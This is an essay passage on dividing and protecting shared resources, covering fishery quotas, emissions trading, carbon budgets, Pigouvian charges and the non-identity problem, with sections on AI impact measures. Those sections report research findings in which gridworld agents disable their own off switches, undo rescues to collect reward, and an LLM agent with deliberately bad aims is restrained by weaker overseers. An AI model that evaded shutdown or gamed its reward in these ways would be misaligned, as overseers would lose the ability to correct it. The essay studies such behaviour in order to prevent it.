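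Among these later works, *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons* (Isaksen and Richter, 2018) presents the most detailed challenge, covering about 800 species in 170 national fishing zones. Isaksen and Richter found that fisheries which later adopted quotas had already been developing differently from the others, which biases a simple before-and-after comparison. They added controls for conditions that changed over time. They also used a country's quotas in other areas, such as forestry, hunting and pollution, to isolate the part of its fishing policy that did not depend on the state of its fish. This second method works only if those other quotas have no separate connection with healthy fisheries. Some doubt remains, because a government that manages pollution quotas well may also be good at policing its fishing boats.

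With quotas, the chance of collapse was still about 7 to 8% lower on average. The benefit took about a decade to appear and was larger where owners could sell their quotas and where the country protected ownership well. But when Isaksen and Richter used direct estimates of the living stock, which exist for only a small part of the sample, the result was no longer statistically significant. Several earlier studies had also found no clear effect on the amount of fish in the sea, although catches fluctuated less. One explanation Isaksen and Richter cite is that quotas help overexploited stocks but make little difference to healthy ones.

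Most of the benefit may come from the total rather than from dividing it. Frank and Oremus studied a 1996 US law that requires managers to reduce the total catch when a stock falls below a scientific threshold, normally to rebuild it within ten years. Most of these fisheries do not use individual quotas. They compared US and EU stocks that had declined to similarly poor levels between 1990 and 2016, because the European Union had no comparable requirement until 2013. The US stocks ended up 52% larger on average than the comparison implied they would have been without the law. Recovery was weaker where boats exceeded the limits, as they often did in New England. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, but it suggests that a sound total with decent enforcement can do a lot to rebuild stocks even where no boat has its own quota.

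Secure shares may still make a safe total easier to adopt, because owners whose shares gain value when fish are plentiful have a reason to support lower catches. Bollier's *Private Property and the Power of Magical Thinking* reports Seth Macinko and Daniel Bromley's argument that short leases work just as well as permanent ownership. The biologist Daniel Pauly proposes letting fishers bid to use the resource for a set time while the public keeps ownership. Permanent, saleable quotas also tend to end up with a few large owners. *Fair Shares* (2026), from the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems, describes US programmes that cap how much quota one owner may hold. An owner who leases quota to the people on the boats may have less interest in how they fish.

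### Trading in pollution

The best-known allowances for pollution came from the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce sulphur dioxide from power stations. As Cole describes it, the government chose an air-quality goal, worked out how far emissions had to fall, and divided the remaining emissions among the plants according to their past records. If the government calculated correctly and each plant kept within its allowances, the country would meet the goal. Plants could also trade allowances, each of which permitted one ton of emissions.

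Trading makes it cheaper to reach the same total. Suppose two plants must each cut 10 tons, and a cut costs $100 a ton at the first and $400 at the second. Without trading, they spend $5,000 in total. If the first cuts 20 tons and sells its spare allowances to the second, they spend $2,000, and any price between $100 and $400 a ton leaves both better off. A boundary rule can allow this trade because both owners consent.

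The final annual limit was 8.95 million tons, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980, and total emissions were below it by 2007. Cole reports that emissions fell further, and at lower cost, than the government had expected. Trading was only part of the reason. Each plant had to install instruments that continuously measured its emissions and sent the data to the regulator, and Cole thinks the programme could not have started without these instruments.

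The people downwind had no say in the trades. A ton released upwind of a large city does more harm than one that blows out to sea, but the programme let plants exchange them one for one. An 1867 St. Louis regulation had a similar flaw. It required chimneys to rise at least 20 feet above the surrounding buildings, which kept smoke off the neighbours mainly by sending it to people farther away. An allowance protects everyone only if a unit does about the same damage wherever it goes.

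Congress declared that the allowances were not property. Cole thinks this was a conceptual mistake, since owners could buy and sell them and exclude everyone else from using them. Congress wanted the government to be free to reduce the number of allowances without compensating their owners. Under a boundary rule, if the manager of the bay grants permanent rights to 100 tonnes and then learns that r is 0.3, cutting the catch would itself cross the boundaries that those rights created. To keep the total safe, the law has to protect the shares from other users but not from corrections to the total.

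The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, applies the method to carbon dioxide. In its trial phase, governments handed out more allowances than companies needed, and by 2007 their price had fallen almost to zero. The EU has since tightened the limit, and by 2024 emissions from the power stations and factories in the system were about half their 2005 level. The EU's target for 2030 is 62% below the 2005 level.

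Some of this fall was due to subsidies for wind and solar power and swings in the economy, rather than to trading. The political scientists Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that the system cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or nearly 4% of the EU's total emissions in those years, even though allowance prices were low. Companies can also move production to countries outside the system, where they don't need allowances. To discourage this, the EU has begun to apply a carbon charge to some imports, including steel and cement.

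### Sharing the remaining carbon budget

Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that the total to divide is closer to a fixed stock than a yearly flow. Climate scientists call this total the remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming passes a chosen level. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international research group, put the budget for 1.5°C at about 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. At current emission rates, that would last about four years.

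Earlier in 2025 another team had estimated that the world could emit 130 billion tonnes from the start of that year and keep an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. Subtracting a year's emissions leaves about 90 billion, roughly half the later figure. Differences in method and data can therefore change everyone's allowance by a factor of two.

The dispute over how to divide the total is just as large. Divided equally, 170 billion tonnes comes to about 21 tonnes per person. At present rates, an average American would use that up in about a year and a half and an average Indian in about ten years. With about 4% of the world's people, the United States would get about 7 billion tonnes. It would get about three times as much if countries received shares in proportion to their current emissions, as US power stations did. If past emissions counted against its share, the United States would get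 nothing, because it has already produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

Each of these divisions keeps to the same total, so the limit that protects the stock gives no reason to prefer one. People in poorer countries can fairly say that grandfathering, which bases shares on past use, rewards whoever polluted most. People in richer countries can reply that their cities and industries cannot change in eighteen months, and that many past emitters did not know about the harm. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets, and nobody has the power to make those targets add up to the budget. An AI told to stay within its owner's carbon allowance would have no agreed figure to use.

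### Harms that do not add up

The philosopher Elizabeth Kahn (2023) studies harms for which nobody in particular seems responsible. In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, she calls a harm essentially aggregative if it results from many uncoordinated acts and is worse than the sum of the wrongs in those acts. She distinguishes three ways this can happen: a total may pass a threshold, as when warming sets off a sudden change in the climate; many differences too small to matter separately may matter together; or the harm may require several different ingredients to combine.

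Allowances work well even when each person's contribution is too small to notice. In Shelly Kagan's adaptation of an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a thousand people each turn a dial that slightly increases the electric current through a victim. The victim can't notice any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. If someone can identify a painless current, each person can be allowed a thousandth of it. Turning the dial further is then a violation, even though that turn alone hurts nobody.

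Thresholds are more difficult because people often discover them only by crossing them. Suppose a lake will turn green and lifeless at some level of phosphorus between 60 and 100 tonnes, with every level equally likely. A total of 80 tonnes carries a 50% risk of this, and 64 tonnes a 10% risk. Allowances can enforce either total, but choosing between them still requires weighing the consequences and deciding how much risk to the lake is acceptable.

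Allowances work even less well when chemicals are harmful only in combination. In Kahn's example, 20 people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release B and 40 release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any amount of all three together produces a gas that kills six people. Dividing a safe total among the 90 people is useless, because the danger does not depend on the total. Banning any one of the chemicals completely would prevent the deaths, and banning A would restrict the fewest people. Kahn draws this solution from Parfit.

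She objects that one disobedient person could cause the deaths. If each of the 20 has an independent 1% chance of breaking the ban while everyone else releases B and C freely, the gas forms about 18% of the time. If the rule bans all three chemicals and each of the 90 has the same 1% chance of disobeying, it forms less than 2% of the time, because all three chemicals must be released for the gas to form. The broader ban is much safer but restricts 70 more people. She also thinks it unfair to burden only the people who happen to use A, since they are no more closely connected with the deaths than anyone else.

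She thinks governments can usually arrange such matters better than individuals because they can assign different duties to different people, share the costs and make it reasonable to expect that others will comply. Where no government has the power to act, as with much of climate change, she argues that people have a duty to help create institutions that can. Meanwhile, they should avoid acts that are likely to contribute to serious harm, if enough restraint could still prevent it. That duty is sensible, but to follow it people must forecast what everyone else will do, which a fixed allowance was supposed to make unnecessary.

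### Vatn's objection to dividing nature

In *The Environment as a Commodity*, the economist Arild Vatn (2000) doubts that much of the environment can be divided. He argues that people can own and trade a thing only if they can say where it begins and ends. They can do this with a fish or a plot of land, but it is much harder with an ecosystem's functions, because these consist of relations between its parts. Even if somebody owned every molecule, he says, that ownership would not cover the processes that connect them.

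His example is the air. The early atmosphere contained no free oxygen, and oxygen was at first a waste product that could harm the organisms producing it. Living things keep it at its present level by continually exchanging materials with one another and with their surroundings. Vatn adds that an ecosystem can often absorb the loss of one species because others take over its role. Each such loss may do no harm when judged alone, but enough of them together can push the system into a different state, so adding up the value of each piece will miss the danger.

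Vatn mainly objects to putting a price on nature, and a limit on total use does not need a price. He wants people to reason together about what to preserve instead of offering one another money, and they could set a total that way before allowing any trade. His point about interdependence is harder to answer. If cod eat herring, the safe catch of herring depends on how many cod remain in the sea, so separate totals for the two species can both be wrong. Managers could set both totals low enough to be safe in any likely combination, but they would have to lower them again for each further interaction they took into account.

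The interdependence also exposes a gap in the derivation. The allowances limit what people take from a stock, but not the damage they do to its growth. Trawlers can all stay within their one-tonne quotas and still wreck the seabed where young fish shelter, lowering the growth rate r from, say, 0.4 to 0.3. Machines could likewise keep to their oxygen allowances while poisoning the plankton that replace the oxygen. To prevent this, regulators would have to find every process that the growth depends on and limit damage to it.

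Some shared goods have no unit to divide. One can count the reports in the review queue and give each agent a few a day, but nobody knows how much trust a lie uses up or how quickly a society restores it. A quota on messages would treat a forged letter from a bank like any other letter, though the forgery might do far more damage than a great many honest ones. Kahn's examples include the small slights that gradually undermine a group's standing, and the mixture of zoning, rents and official rules that leaves many single mothers at risk of homelessness. Nobody could issue allowances for these without first deciding how much each remark or zoning decision contributes to the harm.

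## Judge the effect on the shared resource directly

Estimating how much trust each letter destroys could distinguish the forged bank letter from the honest ones, which a quota on messages can't do. Some economists and AI researchers therefore estimate the damage and make whoever causes it weigh it against the gain. Economists do this with a pollution charge. Since 2016, AI researchers have tried to write something similar into the goals of AI systems.

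### Pigou's charge

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard account in the 1920s in *The Economics of Welfare*. He considered cases where one person provides a paid service to another and incidentally harms third parties who cannot make him compensate them. One of his examples was factory smoke in large towns, which damages buildings and vegetables and makes people spend more on washing, cleaning and artificial light. None of these costs appear in the factory's accounts, so its owner spends too little on preventing smoke. Pigou's main remedy was to tax activities with hidden costs and subsidise those with hidden benefits.

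In modern notation, let factory i emit eᵢ tonnes and earn a profit of πᵢ(eᵢ), and let D(E) be the harm done by all the factories' emissions together, E. Total profit minus total harm is highest when

πᵢ′(eᵢ) = D′(E) for every factory i.

At the best total, the last tonne earns each factory an amount equal to the damage it does to everybody else, D′(E). A factory charged t per tonne keeps emitting until one more tonne would earn it less than t. The government should therefore set t equal to D′(E) at that total.

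Suppose the soot factory emits 100 tonnes a year and does $500,000 of harm, or $5,000 a tonne. Removing the first tonne costs $100, and each further tonne costs $100 more than the one before. With a charge of $5,000 a tonne, the factory removes 50 tonnes, because the fifty-first would cost $5,100 to remove. It spends $127,500 on cleaning and prevents $250,000 of harm. If the harm were $3 per person instead of 50 cents, the charge would be $30,000 a tonne. The factory would then remove all its soot for $505,000 and stay open, whereas a simple ban would have closed it.

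In the 50-cent case, though, 50 tonnes of soot still enter people's lungs without their consent, and the charge goes to the treasury. Nozick would at least have wanted the victims to get the money. Coase (1960) raised a different objection to the analysis in *The Problem of Social Cost*, pointing out that restraining the factory harms its owner too.

Like Rothbard, Pigou thought a firm should not have to pay for ruining a rival with a better product. He reasoned that when better machines lower prices, the buyers' gain offsets the old producers' loss.

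To set the charge, someone has to put a price on the harm. d'Arge and Hunt (1971), in *Environmental Pollution, Externalities, and Conventional Economic Wisdom*, objected that economists estimate the cost of pollution from the prices of other things, as if pollution were the economy's only fault. But those prices also depend on who has money to spend and on wants the economy helped to create. They added that correcting one fault in an economy with several can make matters worse. For example, a charge on one factory's smoke might move production to a dirtier factory that pays no charge.

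### When a limit works better than a charge

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked in 1974 whether a government should charge for pollution or limit its quantity. Let q be the amount of clean-up, B(q) its benefits and C(q) its costs. A government that knew both curves would want the q at which

B′(q) = C′(q) = p.

It could order that amount of clean-up or offer the price p for each unit, and firms would do the same thing either way.

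The choice matters when the government is unsure of the costs. If cleaning turns out to be expensive, firms facing a price will do less of it, which saves money but leaves more pollution than planned. A limit guarantees the amount of clean-up, however much it costs. Weitzman approximated both curves as quadratic and found that the expected advantage of a price over a limit is

Δ ≈ (σ² / 2C″²)(B″ + C″).

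Here σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, C″ is how fast marginal cost rises, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because marginal benefit falls. A price is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit.

Suppose σ² is 100 and marginal cost rises by $2 with each tonne cleaned. On average, the price is better by $12.50 if marginal benefit falls by $1 a tonne, but the limit is better by $75 if it falls by $8 a tonne. Marginal benefit can fall very steeply near a threshold, such as the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming. Weitzman thought prices could go disastrously wrong in many more situations than limits could. His rule favors a price for the soot, because each tonne does about the same harm, and a limit for the atmosphere once oxygen approaches the minimum people need.

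Having many polluters strengthens the case for a price, because under a price those who can clean up cheaply do more of it. If n producers have independent costs, the part of the formula that contains B″ shrinks to 1/n of its size. In the $8 example, a price and a limit are equally good with four producers, and a price is better with more. But this depends on the costs varying independently. A thousand copies of one AI system would probably face much the same costs, so regulating them would be like regulating a single producer.

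*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extended the rule to several governments whose pollution affects one another and who act strategically. If their uncertainties are independent, each should still choose between prices and quantities by comparing the slopes of its own marginal benefit and cost. But the rule gives a country no reason to count the harm its pollution does abroad.

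### The side-effects problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot might damage. The paper therefore suggests a general penalty for changing the environment, or a limited "budget" of change. Researchers now call such a formula an impact measure. The paper treats it as a stand-in for the real aim of avoiding negative externalities, because side effects that everyone likes don't need to be prevented.

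"Change" is hard to define. If the penalty is the distance between the present state of the world and its starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. Designers could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The amount of change also depends on how the designers describe the world. A spinning fan, for example, could count as constantly changing or as not changing.

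Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's potential influence, using a measure called empowerment. Empowerment is the most information that the robot's possible actions could carry about its future surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes provides only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can either press it or not. A robot under this penalty might even break a vase to lose the option of breaking it later.

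### Relative reachability

Researchers at DeepMind proposed a better measure two years later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated two choices that designers have to make: the baseline that they compare the world with, and the way they measure the difference. At each step, the AI receives

r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the difference between them, and β sets the size of the penalty.

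Relative reachability measures how many possible states of the world have become harder for the AI to reach. Let R(x; z) be 1 if the AI can get from x to z at once, less if it takes longer, and 0 if it can never get there. Then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 ),

where the sum runs over every state z, and |S| is the number of states.

If a room has two vases, each whole or broken, and we ignore how long anything takes, the AI can reach all four combinations while both vases are whole. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. Once it has broken both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the AI can get back to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an AI that has already broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

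Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner, and the AI gets a reward for reaching a certain square. When the baseline was the starting state, the AI took the dish off the belt, because it could not undo the meal once the diner had eaten. When the baseline was what would have happened without the AI, the AI left the dish alone.

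This second baseline caused trouble in another gridworld, where the AI got a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the AI, so the AI saved it, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The AI stopped doing it when they used a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. In a third test, relative reachability led the AI to take a longer route instead of pushing a box into a corner where nobody could retrieve it.

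These results show that the choice of baseline matters, but they come from tiny worlds. The exact measure compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. The stepwise baseline also fails to penalize harm that would follow from doing nothing. For example, a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an AI driver would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

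### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best score that the AI could get on extra goal i if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

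PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |,

and the AI maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the reward for its task and SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the scores Qᵢ(s, ∅). The number λ does much the same job as Pigou's charge, because it sets how much reward the AI must gain to make a given amount of change worthwhile.

The extra goals do not have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and tested the method in five gridworlds, where the AI could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet. As few as five random goals were enough to make the AI cautious. Their explanation is that breaking something useful makes many different goals harder to achieve, so protecting a few of them tends to protect the right one too.

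A version that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead, and the switch made no difference until two steps later. In these tests, an AI with λ above 1 never reached the goal, because the penalty outweighed the reward.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an AI could disable its off switch without being penalised, since staying on makes it better able to pursue almost any goal. Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties that compared each action with a world in which the AI had never acted. AIs penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising any change also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

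### A version for language-model agents

Most of these tests involved very simple learning systems. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to agents built on large language models. They replaced the AI's scores on extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety checks. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The method also adjusts λ as it goes:

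λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the loss from the latest action, α is the rate of harm that the user will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty becomes stricter after harm and looser after safe actions.

In a modified software-engineering benchmark, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with deliberately bad aims. In a set of text games, the method greatly reduced ethical violations and still earned reward. The rates of harm came close to the chosen targets. This is encouraging for coding mistakes, but neither test involved a resource that many agents wear down together. The method also learns from harm that has already happened, and it controls the long-run average, so an AI that made the air unbreathable once in a million actions would still have a very low average rate of harm.

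### Applying a baseline to the atmosphere

In the atmosphere case, an AI that used the starting state as its baseline would have a reason to keep the air as it was on the first day. This would protect people even from damage by other companies' machines, but it would also give the AI a reason to stop people from lighting fires, much as the AI in the gridworld took the diner's sushi.

If the baseline is a world where the AI never acted, the AI is not penalized for damage that other machines would have done anyway. It may also undo its own good work. An AI rewarded for cleaning dirty air would have a reason to let the air get dirty again.

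The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting, but the AI has to count a machine's later effects when it decides to build the machine, because by the next step the machine exists even if the AI does nothing. The AI therefore has to look decades ahead, and the usual discounting can reduce the weight of later effects to almost nothing. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996 per step. If a step is a year, harm 30 years away keeps about 89% of its weight, but if a step is a day, it keeps less than a billionth of a billionth. Designers who use short steps would need a discount factor much closer to 1.

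### Whose abilities count

Both measures assess what the AI itself can do. Relative reachability would count the deaths, as long as the description of the world includes the people, because no later action could bring them back. It might not count twenty years of breathlessness that the AI could reverse afterwards. The result of attainable utility preservation depends on the extra goals. If they all concern machinery, thinner oxygen might hardly affect the AI's scores.

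A natural remedy is to count what other agents can do. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed rewarding an AI partly for how well others in its environment can expect to do afterwards. A simple penalty of this kind would be

Σⱼ max( Vⱼ(s′) − Vⱼ(s), 0 ),

where Vⱼ is how well person j can pursue their own goals. People who cannot breathe can pursue hardly any goals, so this penalty covers the atmosphere. It also covers the destruction of somebody's food sources, which davidad's test for a crossing almost certainly does not. For the review queue, it would count what volunteers and honest reporters lose when a flood of reports arrives.

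This approach would help even with AI systems that run the whole economy and then stop maintaining it. A stepwise baseline doesn't penalize doing nothing, so stopping incurs no penalty. But if the AI looks far enough ahead, the penalty applies earlier, each time the AI takes over a job and leaves people less able to manage without it.

But the penalty covers too much. When a better bakery opens, the old baker is less able to earn a living, and the sum includes his loss but not his customers' gain. Pigou would have weighed one against the other. An AI that did the same would be adding up gains and losses across different people, which Nozick's side constraints were meant to rule out. The designers also need a way to compare different people's goals, because otherwise a person with very expensive ambitions could dominate the total.

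### A thousand systems under the threshold

Suppose a thousand AI systems can each do a task worth 100 units by releasing one puff of a pollutant, and the total harm is the square of the number of puffs. Each system is allowed to do up to 10 units of harm, and measures its own harm as if the others were idle. Each therefore measures 1 unit, and all of them go ahead. Together the tasks are worth 100,000 units, but the pollution does 1,000,000 units of harm.

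The result changes if each system takes account of what the others are doing. The thousandth puff adds 1,000² − 999², or 1,999 units of harm, which is far more than the task is worth. The best number of systems is 50, at which point one more puff would add about 100 units. A charge equal to the marginal harm at that total would be correct, but because the systems are identical, they would all be nearly indifferent between acting and not acting. This is Weitzman's case for a limit. Letting 50 of them act would be simpler, but it again raises the question of who gets the allowances.

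The review queue is worse, because the first extra reports do the most damage. When 100 arrive, all the volunteers can read in a day, one more lowers each report's chance of being read that day by about one percentage point. When 10,000 arrive, one more lowers it by about a ten-thousandth of a point. An agent that correctly estimates its own effect on the flooded queue will find almost no harm, and so will the other 999. Weitzman warned that, without the usual assumptions about the shapes of the curves, there may be no price that produces the desired amount.

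Somebody therefore has to decide how busy the queue should be and set the charge or limit to suit that level, not the current one. Pigou similarly wanted an authority to plan each town as a whole. He compared leaving the layout to separate builders with having a different artist independently paint each square inch of a picture. An impact measure inside one AI system can't do this unless its designers give it a target for the whole group.

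### Critch's restatement in terms of boundaries

Critch doubts that so much measuring is usually necessary. According to the *«Boundaries/Membranes» AI safety compilation*, he and his colleagues at Encultured AI would restate many limits on side effects as respect for boundaries. They expect the principles for respecting boundaries to be simple enough to carry over between species and between organisations of different sizes.

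Critch has since applied this idea to impact measures. An AI needs to know when it has done enough and when it is doing too much, and in his view "too much" often means violating the boundary of a living or life-supporting system. His examples include intruding on someone's privacy, moving a company's money without permission, and destroying a beautiful park to build a road. He compares a well-behaved AI to an electrician, who may affect a customer's home through the agreed repairs but may not use the thermostat to send emails.

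He is right about many of the standard examples. The vase in the robot's path normally belongs to somebody, and so do files that an AI deletes by mistake. A boundary rule forbids damaging them, and applying it doesn't require calculating how many future states the damage rules out. It also handles consent more sensibly. If the owner asks the AI to throw the vase away, the AI violates nobody's boundary, yet relative reachability still penalizes the loss, and the reward for the task has to outweigh that penalty.

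But the restatement covers the atmosphere only because Critch includes life-supporting systems. Bad air causes no infiltration, so someone still has to say how much oxygen is enough. His examples of "enough" include enough food for a person and enough highway repairs to prevent damage to cars and the people in them, and an AI can apply either standard only by judging effects. Someone also has to set a threshold for the soot and a limit on pumping from the aquifer, even if somebody gives the aquifer a boundary. The restatement doesn't cover the review queue at all, because every report arrives through the channel that the volunteers opened for it.

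## Whether an act can wrong people who do not yet exist

A limit on pumping protects whoever drinks from the aquifer a century from now. It is harder to protect those people with a rule against crossing boundaries, because they do not yet exist and so have no boundaries to cross when the pumping happens.

The five answers differ in how well they protect people who do not yet exist. Davidad's list can cover the aquifer if its entry for clean water lasts long enough, and so can a safe total divided into allowances. If the aquifer has a boundary of its own, that boundary exists today. An impact measure works if it covers a long enough period and includes people born later. Trespass law works poorly, because Rothbard's courts need a plaintiff who can prove what a particular defendant did to her.

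Harm to future people can raise two separate problems. The first is that the victim does not exist when the agent acts. The second is the non-identity problem, which arises when the act also determines who the victim will be. If someone plants a bomb with a very long timer, its victims may not exist yet, but planting it need not affect who they are. Draining an aquifer raises both problems.

### Rights without a present bearer

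In *Justice, Posterity, and the Environment* (2001), the economist Wilfred Beckerman and the philosopher Joanna Pasek denied that future people have rights. They argued that only something that exists can have properties, and that having a right is a property. They also held that nobody can have a right that cannot be satisfied. For example, no one alive today has a right to see a living dodo, because the species died out before any of us existed. They still thought we have moral obligations to posterity, but not obligations of justice that match anyone's rights.

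Hillel Steiner, one of the defenders of self-ownership who proposed exempting trivial crossings, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. On his theory, a right-holder controls another person's duty and can insist on it or waive it. People whose lives never overlap with ours can do neither, so they have no rights against us. Many philosophers reject this theory because it would also deny rights to newborn babies, who cannot insist on a duty or waive it either. People who do not yet exist also cannot consent, so a boundary rule that forbids every effect on people who have not consented would forbid nearly everything that affects the future.

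Cases of delayed harm, which Joel Feinberg described in the 1980s, count against both arguments. Suppose someone hides a bomb in a kindergarten and sets the timer so far ahead that the children it will kill do not yet exist. He would certainly violate children's rights if the timer were shorter, and it would be strange to say that he violates nobody's rights because it is longer. Robert Elliot's "The Rights of Future People" (1989) explains how he can violate the children's rights even if Beckerman and Pasek are right about existence. Elliot concedes that future people have no rights now, but they will have rights once they exist, and something we do today can cause a breach of those rights then.

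This seems to deal with the bomb. The duty is to avoid causing the breach of a right that somebody has at the time of the breach, so the victim need not exist any earlier. This account works less well for the aquifer because the dodo point applies, and nobody can satisfy a right to draw water from the aquifer once it is dry. A right to enough drinking water from some source is easier to defend, since a pipeline could satisfy it.

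### Checking a whole future

A checking program doesn't have to settle whether future people have rights now. Under the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, it tests a plan against features of the futures that the plan might lead to. Let Pₜ(w) be the set of people alive at time t in a predicted future w, and let cⱼ(t, w) be the size of any crossing of person j's boundary at that time. The program can add up

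C(w) = Σₜ Σ cⱼ(t, w),

where the inner sum runs over everyone in Pₜ(w). A child who will be born in 20 years enters the sum when she is born, and her term becomes large if the bomb goes off. It makes no difference that she did not exist when the bomber set the timer. Davidad's phrase about defending "existing sentient beings" would leave her out if it means beings that exist when the plan starts, but not if it means beings that exist at the time of the crossing.

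The program has to pick out the crossings for which the AI is responsible. It can't require C(w) to be zero, because people will go on assaulting and robbing one another whatever the AI does. Davidad's test identifies those crossings by comparing what happens to a person with what would have happened without the act. That comparison works for the child in the kindergarten, but not for somebody who would never have existed without the act.

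### The depletion argument step by step

Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where one of his main examples was a community that chooses to deplete its resources. The same argument applies to the aquifer. Suppose we score how well people's lives go, with zero for a life barely worth living. The district can conserve its water or pump it cheaply until it runs out.

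| | Conserve | Deplete |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 80 | 85 |
| People alive in 150 years | 80 (group C) | 50 (group D) |

1. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child.
2. Cheap water changes where people settle, whom they meet and when they have children. After 150 years these changes have spread so far that nobody in group D would have existed under conservation.
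3. Life in group D is harder than it could have been for others, but at 50 it is well worth living. Existing is therefore no worse for these people than never existing.
4. Depletion makes nobody in group D worse off. It doesn't make anybody in group C worse off either, because under depletion they never exist. The people alive now gain 5 points each.
5. If an act can be wrong only by making things worse for somebody, depletion is not wrong.

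Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. The premise in the last step is the person-affecting intuition, which is attractive in most other cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. The argument also undermines the usual reason for conserving. The encyclopedia notes that a responsible environmental choice very probably makes no particular future person better off, because it brings different people into existence, who have better lives.

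The argument defeats any rule that applies only when someone is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Nozick would let people cross a boundary if they compensate the victim for her loss, but group D has no loss to compensate, so under his rule the pumpers owe it nothing. A penalty for reducing each person's ability to pursue their own goals would not apply either, because the pumping did not reduce that ability for anyone in group D.

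A rule against physical crossings does somewhat better, since a crossing does not have to leave the victim worse off. Suppose the district also buries drums of solvent that rust through after 150 years and contaminate the drinking water. The solvent enters people's bodies without their consent, and they can object to that even if they would not exist without the policy of burying it. But a dry well puts nothing into anyone's body, so the rule would forbid the solvent and allow the pumping, even if the pumping did far more damage.

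### Replies to the depletion argument and their costs

Some philosophers change the definition of harm. On a threshold account, an act harms a person if it causes her to be below a certain level of well-being, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. If T is the threshold and wⱼ is how well person j's life goes, the harm is

hⱼ = max(T − wⱼ, 0).

With a threshold of 60, depletion harms everyone in group D by 10 points, and conservation harms nobody in group C.

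There are independent reasons to doubt that harming someone always means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In an example by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane onto an island whose people he cannot reach in any other way. One bar breaks an islander's arm, but the islander keeps the gold and ends up better off overall. The rich man still seems to have harmed him. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) lists Shiffrin among several philosophers who reject the comparative view of harm. MacAskill and Mogensen have the impression that the view appeals mostly to consequentialists.

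The threshold account has problems of its own. On this account, depletion that left group D at 65 would harm nobody, although the district could have had residents at 80 instead. In a region so poor that every policy leaves people at 55 or below, every policy harms all the future residents, and perhaps so does having children there. Davidad's entry for clean water is similar to a threshold, because it sets a minimum that doesn't depend on who will drink the water or whether they would otherwise have existed. It shares the first problem, because it allows an AI to use up everything above the minimum.

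Another reply is that an act can wrong someone without harming them. In an example by the philosopher James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. Boundary rules rely on the same idea. Someone who breaks into your house to water your plants has crossed a boundary even if the plants are healthier as a result.

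It is harder to say which right the pumping violates. If it is a right to a working aquifer, nobody could have satisfied it for group D, since every future with a working aquifer contains different people, whereas the airline could have sold the man a ticket. Parfit also suggested that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right. That objection is weaker, since the passenger can be very glad he missed the flight and still resent how the airline treated him.

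One could describe the wrong as discrimination against people born later. In a paper that Mosquera and Torpman (2024) summarise in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, Katharina Berndt Rasmussen concludes that this charge does not fit, partly because of the non-identity problem and partly because present and future people do not form a community in which one could compare their social positions. She does not deny that there is unfairness between generations.

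The remaining reply does not require a victim. Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live whichever policy we choose, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the people who would have lived instead. Under this impersonal principle, depletion is the worse policy because 50 is less than 80.

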